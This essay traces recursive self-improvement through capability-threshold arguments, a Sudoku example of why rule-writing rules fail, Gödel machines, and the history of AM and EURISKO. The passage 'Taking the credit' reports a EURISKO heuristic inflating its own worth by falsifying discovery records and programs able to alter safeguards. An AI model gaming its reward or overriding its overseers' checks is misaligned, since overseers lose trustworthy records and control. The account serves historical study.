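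This answers the argument about bias fairly well, since many learners with different preferences can explore more possibilities than one, but it doesn't settle the matter. Modern science is only a few centuries old, which is a short time for a limit to become noticeable, and Hall's argument assumes that somebody has already built a human-level AI. The argument is also about communities, so it gives less support to the hope that a single program will improve itself alone.

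Hall guessed that the average individual mind falls just short of universality, and that people with the ability of research scientists may be above it. He based this partly on IQ scores, though he admitted that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. He concluded that self-improvement would take off only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, which would make it slower than many people imagined. He also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but writing code has turned out to be one of the things language models do best.

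### Designers on a scale

Suppose we can rank every designer on a numerical scale, and a designer at level x can build a system at level f(x) but no higher. A designer can then build a designer better than itself only if f(x) is greater than x. The table gives three invented versions of f, and in each row every system builds the next one.

| Rule | First designer | Next three designers |
|---|---|---|
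| f(x) = x + 0.2(x − 100) | 95 | 94, 92.8, 91.4 |
| f(x) = x + 0.2(x − 100) | 105 | 106, 107.2, 108.6 |
| f(x) = 1.1x | 100 | 110, 121, 133.1 |
| f(x) = 100 + 0.5x | 100 | 150, 175, 187.5 |

The first rule has a threshold at 100, similar to von Neumann's. Designers at 95 and 105 differ by only 10, but the first starts a decline and the second starts a series that rises faster and faster. The last rule has no threshold, and its first step is the biggest in the table. But each gain is half the one before, so the series levels off at 200.

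Chalmers gives conditions for an explosion that fit this scale well. He considers the greatest amount of any ability that a system can give to something it makes, which is f(x) here. He calls the ability self-amplifying if people can make a system with more of it than they have and the proportionality thesis holds from there on.

People at 95 under the first rule don't meet the first condition. Chalmers calls this possibility "failure of takeoff", where more intelligent systems could exist but people can't build one from their starting point. Under the last rule, people at 100 easily meet the first condition, but the series fails the second because of what Chalmers calls diminishing returns. Raising the designer from 100 to 150, a 50% increase, raises what it can build only from 150 to 175, about 17%.

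Chalmers thinks failure of takeoff is unlikely, because people seem able to emulate physical systems such as brains and then improve on them. The claim that people can improve on them is close to what a sceptic would deny. Emulating a brain would show that people can build something as intelligent as themselves, and Chalmers agrees that better emulation alone won't produce anything more intelligent. Ordinary software gives his view some support, since almost every program anyone has written has turned out to be improvable.

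Chalmers worries more about diminishing returns. He replies that small differences in ability can make a large difference to what a designer produces, and compares Turing with an average person, who would design nothing as important as a computer. I doubt this comparison is strong evidence, because Turing had colleagues and other people were designing computers at about the same time. It also compares two people, so we can learn little from it about the shape of f far above the human level. But Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold for enough steps, perhaps a hundred, to get from human intelligence to something far beyond it.

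There is little evidence about the real f. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but computers clearly hadn't become 33 million times as intelligent. That is good reason not to expect intelligence to rise in proportion to hardware. But f relates a designer's ability to the ability of what it designs, and a better designer might find ways to get much more from the same hardware.

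Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as a logarithmic one. People who disagree about diminishing returns may partly be using different scales.

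Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, says that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed to start recursive self-improvement. He guesses it is about human level but doesn't rule out a lower level. He also leaves open whether a system just starting out would improve faster because it has more easy gains available, or more slowly because it is less capable.

So far each designer has worked alone, but Pitrat never intended to. Suppose he is at 95 under the first rule. Alone, he can build only a system at 94, and if he leaves that system to build the next one, the next one will be worse still. But suppose he keeps the system as an assistant, and it adds a tenth of its own level to his. Together they work at 95 + 9.4 = 104.4 and build a system at about 105.3. That system is above the threshold, which neither of them could cross alone, and it can carry on without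 him.

The outcome depends on how much the assistant adds. If it adds only 5% of its level, the pair works at 99.7 and builds a slightly better assistant, which brings the pair a little closer to 100. However many times they repeat this, they never get past 100. If the assistant adds 5.2% of its level, the first pair also falls just short, but the assistant it builds is good enough for the second pair to reach 100.2, so in this case a disappointing first version would be no reason to give up.

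These figures and functions are invented, and a real assistant might add nothing if it were good only at things its author already did well. Yampolskiy notes that mixed teams of people and AI have done very well at chess and at proving theorems, and he would be surprised if they had no advantage in designing AI. The dispute is about the real shape of f and how much a machine less intelligent than its author can add.

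## Why is a rule that writes rules harder to get right than an ordinary rule?

A program that takes over part of its author's work, as Pitrat wanted, has to write some of its own rules. Somebody must first write the rules that generate them, and these are harder to get right than ordinary rules. A Sudoku solver is small enough to show why.

### One missing word

A Sudoku player fills each of the grid's 81 cells with a digit from 1 to 9 so that no digit appears twice in any row, column or 3 × 3 box. The nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes make 27 groups of cells. A simple solver keeps a list of the digits that are still possible in each cell. A programmer could write one rule for each group by hand, such as "if a cell in row 4 holds a digit, remove that digit from the lists of the other cells in row 4".

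The programmer could instead write a single rule-writing rule: "if these cells must all differ, write a rule that removes any value placed in one of them from the others' lists". Given a description of Sudoku, it writes all 27 rules. If a variant also forbids repeated digits on each of the two long diagonals, it writes 29, with no extra work for the programmer.

If the programmer leaves out the word "other", all 27 rules are wrong, because each one also removes a value from the cell that holds it. When the solver reaches a 5 printed in the grid, it removes 5 from that cell's list, finds nothing left and reports that the puzzle has no solution. If the programmer had made the same mistake while writing the row 4 rule by hand, only that rule would be wrong.

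A programmer looking for the cause might find that the row 4 rule emptied the list. The program wrote that rule, and correcting it doesn't help much, because the column and box rules empty the same list. Even if the programmer corrects all 27 rules, the mistake comes back the next time the program reads the description and rewrites its rules. The fault is in the rule that writes them, one step away from the symptom, and it would be two steps away if another rule had written that rule.

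This mistake is at least easy to notice, since every puzzle fails. Restoring one word corrects all 27 rules, which is easier than finding 27 different slips in rules written by hand. Mistakes that affect only some puzzles are much worse.

### Puzzles nobody has tried yet

With "other" back in place, the rule-writing rule passes every Sudoku test. The program's next puzzle uses the same grid, but each group contains the digits 1 to 7 once each and two blank cells. The solver treats "blank" as one more value. The puzzle's description requires all the cells in a group to differ, except that blanks may repeat.

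The rule-writing rule responds to "must all differ" but has no provision for exceptions, so it writes the usual 27 rules. All 27 are wrong, although the rule that wrote them has not changed. Once the solver has found one blank in a row, the rule for that row removes "blank" from the other eight cells. That leaves only seven digits for eight cells, so the solver reports that the puzzle is impossible.

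More Sudoku tests would not have revealed the problem, because a finished Sudoku has no blanks. Writing the row 4 rule requires thinking only about what can happen in row 4, but a rule that writes rules has to work for every puzzle anyone might give the program, including puzzles nobody has invented yet.

A programmer can also rely on a fact without noticing it. Another Sudoku rule is "if only one cell in a group can still hold a certain digit, put the digit there". It works because a group has nine cells and there are nine digits, so every digit has to appear in the group. A programmer might tell the program to write this rule for any group whose cells must all differ. But in Kakuro, a number puzzle laid out like a crossword, such a group may have only three cells, so six of the nine digits don't appear in it. The rule could then force a digit into a cell where it doesn't belong.

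### New rules among old ones

Suppose the solver already has 100 rules when the program adds its 27. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 rules and 8,001 among 127, so 27% more rules make 62% more pairs. Any of those pairs could cause trouble, even if both rules are right on their own. For example, one old rule might guess a digit when the solver is stuck, and another might undo only what the original 100 rules did because of a wrong guess. After the first wrong guess, the digits that the new rules removed will still be missing from the lists.

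Davis doubted that people could prevent conflicts for long by giving each rule conditions so precise that only one rule ever applies. Whoever wrote a new rule would have to compare it in detail with every existing rule, and its conditions would depend on whatever other rules happened to be there. Any later change could mean revising many rules' conditions.

Most pairs of rules are harmless, though, and a program can help to find the others. Porcheron wrote one for his thesis, called MILORE, with 500 meta-rules, 400 of which analysed and compiled other rules. MILORE built a graph that connected two rules if the action of one might satisfy a condition of the other. Such a graph greatly reduces the number of pairs to examine, but a connection isn't necessarily a mistake, since rules often need to work together.

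Some interactions are hard to find because nobody recorded the reason for an earlier choice. Davis and Buchanan describe a system in which one set of rules gets priority 6 and another gets priority 5. Later, the program lowers the priority of the first set for an unrelated reason. This causes a bug if the first set had to run before the second, but nobody could tell from the number 6 that the order mattered. A programmer might remember why it did, while a meta-rule that adjusts priorities can use only the numbers.

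### Which rule deserves the credit?

A new rule can be correct and still not be worth having. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) gives the example of advice to compose two operations (apply one to the result of the other) and study the result. 100 operations can be paired in up to 10,000 ways. If the program keeps all the results as new operations, the next round could produce more than 100 million. Lenat called advice like this "an explosive" rather than a heuristic. His safer version applies only under certain conditions, including that both operations have already proved valuable.

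It is usually impossible to tell how valuable a rule is until the program has used it for a while, and even then it is hard to know which rules were responsible for a result. In AM, each discovery relied on more than 30 heuristics, and almost every heuristic contributed to dozens of discoveries. Giving all the heuristics equal credit would reward some that made little difference. Rerunning the program without each heuristic in turn would undervalue any two that can do each other's job. A rule that writes rules is even harder to judge. It may have written 26 useful rules and one disastrous one, and its value depends on all of them, but each of those rules also worked alongside others.

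In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) describes an earlier method of his that avoids dividing credit among a program's changes to itself. From time to time, the program checks whether rewards have come faster since each change, and undoes any change after which they haven't. This can preserve a change whose only benefit was to prepare for a later one. But a useless change might also survive because a good one happened to come soon after it.

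### Damage to the part that makes changes

Suppose the Sudoku solver also has a meta-rule that tidies up by deleting any rule not used in the last hundred puzzles. The rule-writing rule runs only when somebody introduces a new kind of puzzle, so the program deletes it after a hundred ordinary Sudokus.

The solver still solves Sudoku as well as before, and perhaps slightly faster because it has one fewer rule to consider, so the change looks like an improvement in every Sudoku test. The damage appears only when someone gives the program a new kind of puzzle, because it can no longer write rules for it. It also can't write a replacement for the rule it deleted. If the row 4 rule had been faulty instead, the program could still have written better rules.

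The programmer could forbid changes to the most important rules, but then the program could never improve them. Keeping old copies of the rules is less restrictive, but somebody still has to notice the damage and know which copy to restore.

### Rules that only choose

Some meta-rules are less risky. Davis developed TEIRESIAS alongside MYCIN, a medical program that identified the organisms causing infections. For each question, MYCIN collected the relevant rules and tried them all. Davis's meta-rules could reorder or remove these rules before MYCIN tried them.

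He explains meta-rules with an imaginary program that gives investment advice. If the leading economic indicators have been rising for several months, a meta-rule marks the rules that depend on a coming recession as unlikely to be useful. The program moves those rules towards the end of the list, because finding out whether a recession is coming takes a lot of work.

If the meta-rule is wrong, the program wastes some time but can still reach the recession rules later. Davis stressed that he used meta-rules to judge whether other rules were likely to be useful, never whether they were valid. If he had added "the indicators have not been rising" to the conditions of the recession rules, the program could never have detected a recession while the indicators were rising. Removing a rule from the list is more dangerous because the program may lose evidence it needs, so the program did this only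 when a meta-rule's conclusion was certain. A similar meta-rule for Sudoku might have the solver try rows before boxes. A bad choice would slow the solver but would not make it put a 5 in the wrong place.

Mistakes are hard to see even in meta-rules that only choose among other rules. The first MYCIN meta-rule that Davis and Buchanan print applies when a culture did not come from a sterile source, but their explanation of it refers to organisms from a sterile site. One of the two must be a mistake. To find out which, a reader has to work out which rules the meta-rule would remove and for which patients. A doctor could check an ordinary diagnostic rule more directly.

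The experience with TEIRESIAS was also limited. Davis reports that only about a dozen meta-rules were completed, and MYCIN was still small enough to try all its rules without them. TEIRESIAS allowed meta-rules about meta-rules, to any number of levels, but he found no examples, though he had not looked very hard.

TEIRESIAS did help create new rules, but an expert supplied the content. The expert typed a rule in English, and the program translated it by filling in templates, then compared it with similar rules. In Davis and Buchanan's investment example, most rules that mentioned the client's tax bracket and attention to the market also mentioned investment experience, so the program proposed adding the condition that the client's experience is moderate. It chose "moderate" to fit the client in the current example, so the condition might be too narrow, and the expert had to decide whether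 to accept it.

### Checking without running

Rules that write rules are much harder to write because no program can tell, for every new rule, whether it is good just by examining it. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for any property of what programs do, including intelligence, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can always determine whether a program solves Sudoku correctly. Suppose one could. Take any program P, and build a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then runs a working Sudoku solver. The new program solves Sudoku if and only if P eventually stops, so the checker could determine whether any given program eventually stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

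A particular rule may still be easy to check. If two cells must differ and one holds a 5, the other can't hold a 5, and this short argument proves the elimination rule. Schmidhuber also points out that the theorem concerns infinite ranges of cases, whereas a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime. But that number can still be far too large to test. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed Sudoku grids, and a program checking a million a second would need about 200 million years.

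Proving that a rule is correct doesn't show that it is useful. Its usefulness depends on which puzzles people give the program, how fast the computer is and what the other rules can already do. The usual way to find out is to run the program.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would replace these trials with proof. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on what mathematics can and can't prove used statements that refer to themselves. The Gödel machine could rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving the change was useful.

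It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The designer also gives it axioms describing what each hardware instruction does, the machine's own initial code, what is known about the environment and what counts as success. A typical measure of success is the utility u, the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

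u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each moment and E stands for the expected value.

The proof searcher tries out small programs, each of which can propose a rewrite and build a proof about it. They can add a line to a proof only by using an axiom, drawing an inference from earlier lines or recording an observation of the machine's own state. This keeps invalid steps out. The search succeeds when it produces a proof of

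u(make this rewrite at time t) > u(keep the present program and go on searching).

The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

The right-hand side includes any better rewrites the machine might find later, so the inequality is false if the machine would do better to wait for one of them. A rewrite that damages the machine's ability to improve also has a lower u, because u covers the rest of the machine's life. The tidying rule in the Sudoku solver would probably fail this test if one of the axioms was that new kinds of puzzles were coming. In theory, the Gödel machine therefore avoids both destructive changes and the problem of dividing up credit.

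The difficulty is finding the proofs. The initial searcher gives each small program w a probability P(w), and in round i it runs w for 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A program with a probability of 1/1,024 gets one step in round 10 and 1,024 steps in round 20. If w needs f steps to produce the right proof, the total number of search steps is roughly proportional to f/P(w).

Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in a limited sense, because 1/P(w) stays the same however hard the problem becomes. But with ten possible instructions, a particular program of 50 instructions has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so the search could take around 10⁵⁰ times as long as the program itself. He expected the machine to speed up its own searcher. Some such improvements should be easy to prove, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine with almost no overhead, but the original, slow searcher would still have to find the first improvement.

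The proofs also depend on the axioms. If the designer leaves out of them the fact that blanks may repeat, the machine may prove that a harmful rule is useful. Schmidhuber allows the axioms to describe a range of possible environments with probabilities, so the designer need not know exactly how the world works. But the fewer assumptions the axioms contain, the harder it will usually be to prove that a change helps.

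Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber was not worried, because in those cases "humans cannot do much either". That seems to overlook how often people try a change without proof and keep it if it works. His argument is stronger when trials are impractical. For example, testing how well a way of behaving works over a whole lifetime leaves no time to use the result.

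Nobody had built a Gödel machine by 2013, when *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* proposed a more restricted kind of self-improving system to avoid the Gödel machine's "intractable issues". Later systems mostly use tests instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine judges its changes by how well the new version does on benchmark tasks, and AIDE², described in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

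Tests can mislead too. If a program tries 1,000 useless changes and each has a 1% chance of looking good by luck, about ten will pass. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better test score is not enough to justify a change if the program can keep enlarging the set of versions it could become without getting enough new data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical standard that limits the risk of accepting bad changes over the whole series. A stricter standard lets fewer bad changes through, but the program must test more or miss more good ones.

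### Why compilers work

Compilers are an obvious objection to this. They are programs that write programs, and people rely on them every day to translate code that their developers never saw. Parser generators take a language's grammar and write a program that analyses sentences in that language.

These generators work well because their task is exactly specified. The definition of a programming language specifies what each program should do, and the definition of the processor specifies what each instruction does. A translation is correct if its instructions do what the program should do. A compiler's author can't foresee every program, but every program is built from a known set of parts, such as loops and assignments, combined in known ways. Davis makes a similar distinction between well-structured problems, which a fixed sequence of steps can solve, and ill-structured ones, where choosing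 the next step is an informed guess. He puts the problems of AI in the second group.

Even compiler engineers need experiments, because a program usually has many correct translations and the specification doesn't determine which is fastest. Engineers often have to time the translations to find out.

Porcheron's MILORE shows that exact specification can also make reflection manageable. It accepted rules in any order and compiled them into efficient programs. When Porcheron applied it to about forty of its own meta-rules, the compiled version ran slightly faster than the starting version, for which he had to specify the order of the steps himself. MILORE's task was to make given rules run efficiently without changing what they did, so Porcheron could check the result by comparing the two versions' answers and running times.

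The Sudoku rule-writing rule is a small compiler that translates "these cells must all differ" into instructions for a solver. If its author defines "differ" precisely, including what happens with blanks, one proof can cover every group in every puzzle that fits the definition. Finding a new way to solve hard Sudokus is less well specified, but a programmer can still test a new method by timing the solver on a large collection of puzzles. Pitrat wanted rules that would help a program do AI research, and nobody has an exact specification for such rules or a quick way to test them.

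## What happened when AM and EURISKO searched for new heuristics?

Ideas in mathematics and games are much easier to test than ideas about AI research, and Lenat started with mathematics. In 1976 he finished AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematical concepts but did not try to prove anything. He then spent six years on EURISKO, which searched for new heuristics as well as new concepts.

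### How AM worked

AM began with 115 simple concepts, such as union, deletion and equality. In his doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) describes each concept as a record with a couple of dozen slots for things like its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Most slots were empty, and filling one in was a task. AM started with around 2,000 tasks.

AM kept its tasks on an agenda, with reasons for doing each one. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons, collected the heuristics that might help and carried them out. Lenat attached each of the 243 heuristics to the most general concept it was relevant to, so AM had to consider only the heuristics attached to the concept it was working on and to more general concepts. A heuristic could fill in one of a concept's slots, add a task to the agenda or define a new concept, which came with its own empty slots.

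In an example from Lenat, AM starts with the task of finding equal sets. One heuristic had AM test random pairs of sets, and a few pairs were equal while hundreds were not. Because over 90% of the tests failed, a second heuristic added a task to look for weaker versions of equality. AM's definition required the first elements of two collections to match and the remaining elements to be equal too. A third heuristic made new definitions by deleting one of these requirements. Deleting the second leaves "starts with the same element", which is not very useful. Deleting the first leaves a test that removes elements from both collections one at a time without comparing them, and succeeds when both run out together, which means they have the same length.

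AM used this idea to arrive at the concept of number. Its CANONIZE operation searched for a way to change lists so that any two of the same length became equal. Replacing every element with the symbol T does this, since (cat, dog, hen) and (7, 2, 9) both become (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "numbers". AM went on to find addition, multiplication, divisors and primes. It restricted addition to primes, compared the results with the even numbers, and reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

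In its longest run, which took one hour of computing time, AM defined about 200 new concepts, and Lenat considered roughly half of them reasonable. It also conjectured that every number has only one factorisation into primes. Lenat wrote that AM had found no mathematics "new-to-Mankind" purely on its own, although it had inspired a couple of small new results.

### Where AM stalled

AM did poorly in number theory because all its heuristics came from set theory. If it was studying twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), it had no heuristics about them, or about primes, divisors, multiplication or addition, and had to go back to set union to find any. AM began to define useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. It also conjectured that 3, 5 and 7 are the only three primes spaced two apart. This is true, because one of any three numbers spaced like that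 is divisible by 3, but AM had no explanation for it.

Lenat concluded that a program needs new heuristics for each new field it opens up. He had some evidence for this. When he gave AM concepts from plane geometry, it soon began to produce the same kind of rubbish, and adding heuristics about geometry delayed the decline. (His thesis had been more cheerful, and reported that AM was almost as productive in geometry as in its original field.)

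Lenat expected it to be straightforward to have a program find heuristics itself. A heuristic could be treated as another kind of concept, and AM's methods could change it just as they had changed equality. In a letter to colleagues, Lenat (1977) said he was already finalising the design of AM's successor. Six years later, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, admitted that learning new heuristics was "much more difficult than was realized initially" and claimed only "some successes".

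### Short definitions and long heuristics

Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* that when he first let heuristics work on each other, "time after time, the results were terrible." To explain this, he and Brown had to look again at why AM had worked.

AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language whose programs are lists that another program can take apart and change. For example, it defined a set of sets as a set whose elements are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a list of lists, which is also worth studying. Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp to write because McCarthy based the language on mathematics. Lenat decided that AM had been exploring short Lisp programs, and that it did well because so many of them happened to define useful mathematics. He wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

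Each heuristic had an if-part and a then-part, and some of these parts were more than a page of Lisp. When AM's methods changed or combined heuristics, the new ones were almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

This also gave Lenat a new explanation for AM's decline. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to them became less likely to produce anything good. AM may have lacked heuristics about numbers, or it may have needed a language that could express ideas about numbers briefly. Both can be true, because a good heuristic can rule out many of the bad changes, but Lenat came to think that a suitable representation was even more necessary than new heuristics.

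*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) presents a model of discovery in which an explorer collects examples, notices patterns, forms conjectures and makes new definitions, then starts again with those definitions. AM already did this. Lenat added that the explorer must sometimes work out new heuristics from experience and, more rarely, change the representation.

### Heuristics in small pieces

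EURISKO's heuristics had dozens of small slots in place of a large if-part and a large then-part. Lenat found many of these slots by looking for code that heuristics had in common. For instance, many heuristics printed something just before they finished, so he created a slot for what to print at the end and moved those instructions into it. He kept doing this until no general if-part or then-part was left. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old methods of changing and combining code began to produce good heuristics.

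Giving each slot a definite purpose also helped. Code in the slot for defining new concepts always has a similar format and should take about ten seconds per concept. A program can use facts like these to make sensible changes, but it has no such guidance for a line in the middle of a page-long then-part.

No fixed set of slots would be enough, because work in a new field would eventually make the entries long again. EURISKO therefore looked for new kinds of slot too, and found about one for every seven heuristics. When it was designing circuits, the slot that listed a device's parts sometimes had hundreds of entries, so a heuristic split it into separate slots for gates, wires and other kinds of part.

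Lenat did not separate meta-rules from ordinary rules. Heuristics were concepts too, so any heuristic that worked on concepts could also work on heuristics. EURISKO later separated the two itself, and kept the distinction because running a heuristic on other heuristics usually took much longer. Lenat thought this made sense, since a program can test a new mathematical concept by looking for examples of it, but may have to create and test a dozen new concepts to test a new heuristic.

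### One bad change

Lenat describes a change to a heuristic labelled H12. EURISKO had used H12 many times, and it had another heuristic for generalising any operation that had often succeeded. A heuristic counts as an operation, so EURISKO added a task to generalise H12.

Two tests determined when H12 acted. A quick one picked out situations where H12 might be relevant, and a more thorough one checked whether it was. The quick test's conditions were joined by "and", so all had to be true. EURISKO replaced "and" with "or" to produce H12′.

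H12′ passed its quick test much more often, but its thorough test rejected all the extra situations. H12′ therefore never did anything that H12 would not have done, and its quick test was no faster, so EURISKO deleted it.

The program then wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented this mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, another generalising the quick test, and another changing the main connective in any slot. One failure wasn't enough to tell which of these heuristics was right, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. It eventually kept two new rules for improving heuristics from the failed attempt to improve H12: the one about "and" and "or", and a variant of the one about the quick test.

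### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's most famous success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in the Traveller series. Each player has a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships, subject to more than 100 pages of rules. A ship has about 50 parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so there are too many possible fleets to try them all. Lenat had never played the game. He typed in 146 concepts that described it and gave EURISKO a starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program changed fleets, simulated battles between them and looked for rules that would have picked the winner.

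EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of its opponents had about 20 ships, each with one huge weapon. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the enemy's, which left 81 against 15. After four exchanges it was 46 against 1, and the fifth destroyed the last enemy ship.

EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules to remove most of the fleet's advantages, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Many of its old designs were now useless or illegal, but Lenat reports that most of its general heuristics about the game still held. One was to choose a value just short of the most extreme possible. EURISKO used it to design a ship with almost no defence, and that ship was important in the final round. This is probably the best evidence that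 a heuristic EURISKO had found made its later work easier, although that work was on another version of the same game.

Most of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the simulation. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect. Lenat did not mind, because he wanted to win the tournament. But finding loopholes in a simulation is different from learning about naval warfare, and he doubted that many of the discoveries would apply to real ships.

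Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and he reviewed the results every 12 hours or so, about a hundred times in all. He deleted heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. Lenat wrote that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone, but he reports no runs without his reviews for comparison, so the percentages are only his impression. EURISKO came up with all the unusual designs. His reviews helped with the harder job of working out which new heuristics were any good, and he sometimes caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time.

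### Circuits, mathematics and its own code

Lenat also used EURISKO to design chips with several layers of components. At first it combined regions of semiconducting material and soon reproduced some well-known devices, including a common type of transistor. James Gibbons, the Stanford professor who advised the project, decided that this level was too low and suggested representing the paths along which current flows. That change made the later results possible. Heuristics about symmetry almost immediately led to a small device that computes two logical functions at once, and EURISKO found a few heuristics about circuits, such as alternating the direction of the wires from one metal layer to the next. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the work took around ten times as many hours as designing the fleets.

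Mathematics was a more direct test, because EURISKO was supposed to find the heuristics that AM had lacked. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Only 11 of these were valuable new heuristics, or about one every 45 hours. One useful heuristic was that if you will use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. EURISKO found this after multiplying numbers quickly and factorising them slowly. But it found no powerful heuristics specific to sets or numbers, so it did not solve the problem that had led Lenat to build it.

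Lenat suggested that people had already explored elementary mathematics too thoroughly, or that he had organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. The game and the circuits were less explored, and the program could test its ideas about them by simulation. He used these differences to explain EURISKO's successes but admitted that the argument was circular, because he had worked out what makes a field suitable by looking at where the program had succeeded.

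EURISKO also tried to improve its own code. Lisp has a fast test for whether two things are the same object and a slower one for whether they are equal, and EURISKO tried replacing one with the other. Most of these swaps were useless or caused bugs, but a few helped. Lenat also let EURISKO try to improve the code that controlled the whole system, but those changes always caused bugs.

### Taking the credit

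One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had nearly the highest worth possible. Lenat was excited, but he couldn't see what was so good about it. He eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Telling which heuristics deserve credit is hard even when the records are accurate, and H59 was changing the records. Lenat found this kind of trick particularly difficult to prevent because EURISKO's heuristics had access to all its code and could change any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it, even to improve it.

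Another heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should delete them. Fortunately, this heuristic was also machine-written, so EURISKO deleted it near the start.

### Why did AM work?

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna called AM's performance impressive but complained that its techniques were obscure, which made the program hard for other researchers to build on. Lenat and Brown replied in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with their explanation about Lisp. They also asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that such programs find. They had developed their explanation of why AM worked by looking back at AM and EURISKO, so it still needed an independent test.

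Kenneth Haase of MIT tried to rebuild the programs. He had studied Lenat's papers, talked to Lenat and spent some hours using EURISKO. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) reports that a prototype of his program Cyrano reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. This is fairly good evidence that AM's methods could do much of what Lenat had claimed, though it leaves the other half unexplained.

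Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, also looked at CANONIZE, the operation that had led AM to numbers. Lenat had described it in very general terms, but according to Haase it recognised only a few simple changes to lists, such as adding, deleting or rearranging elements. These changes can't reveal further structure in a list of identical Ts, so AM used CANONIZE only once. AM also had no concept of "all lists with three elements", only the list (T, T, T), and Lenat supplied the connection between the two by calling the list a number. The difference between Lenat's description of CANONIZE and what it could do supports Ritchie and Hanna's complaint.

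Haase concluded that a discovery program will get stuck unless its methods can work on the concepts they produce. For example, one of AM's heuristics defines a new class from the overlap of two others. The result is a class, so the heuristic can use it again. Haase gave Cyrano a new version of CANONIZE that produces classes too, such as all lists with five elements. He hoped Cyrano would eventually find ideas like rational numbers, but by 1987 it had not.

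This adds to Lenat and Brown's explanation, because even a program that starts with a very suitable language may make discoveries that lead it into areas where its methods don't work. Lenat had hoped that heuristics about heuristics would prevent this. Haase thought a designer could do much of this in advance by building in general ways of forming concepts, but that a program would still need to revise its heuristics as the number of possibilities grew.

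Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained in *Lenat's AM program* (1987) that more than ten years after AM, nobody understood why it had worked. Lenat had first credited its heuristics and then its representation. In 1987, he and Edward Feigenbaum blamed the limits of AM and EURISKO on a lack of everyday knowledge, which Lenat was by then trying to supply in a project called Cyc. Nobody had tested any of these explanations rigorously.

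Dietterich suspected that AM's ways of creating concepts led to a lot of interesting mathematics. If so, a program could try all the possibilities without heuristics and not take enormously longer. He also thought AM seldom changed the Lisp definitions themselves, so they could not explain its success. As evidence, he described a program by Weimin Shen at Carnegie Mellon University that applied a set of operations by brute force. It rediscovered eleven concepts, including addition, square roots and logarithms, without changing the internal definitions of the concepts it started with.

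Haase had already accepted part of this argument. He noted that multiplication was only one step away from AM's starting concepts and divisors were only five steps away, so an exhaustive search would have found them eventually. He was more impressed that AM had defined primes and noticed that they were interesting. Primes are not among the concepts that Dietterich lists for Shen's program. Good concepts in elementary mathematics may be quite easy to produce but harder to pick out, and Lenat helped EURISKO pick them out.

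Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain it. In the same year, Haase praised Lenat for following up AM's failures when most AI researchers would have moved on to something else. Both were partly right. Lenat had experimented on AM, for example by changing its starting concepts, and found it more robust than he expected. He also built EURISKO to overcome AM's limits. But EURISKO had different slots and heuristics, worked in different fields and ran hundreds of times as long, so its successes do not show which changes mattered.

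### The recovered code

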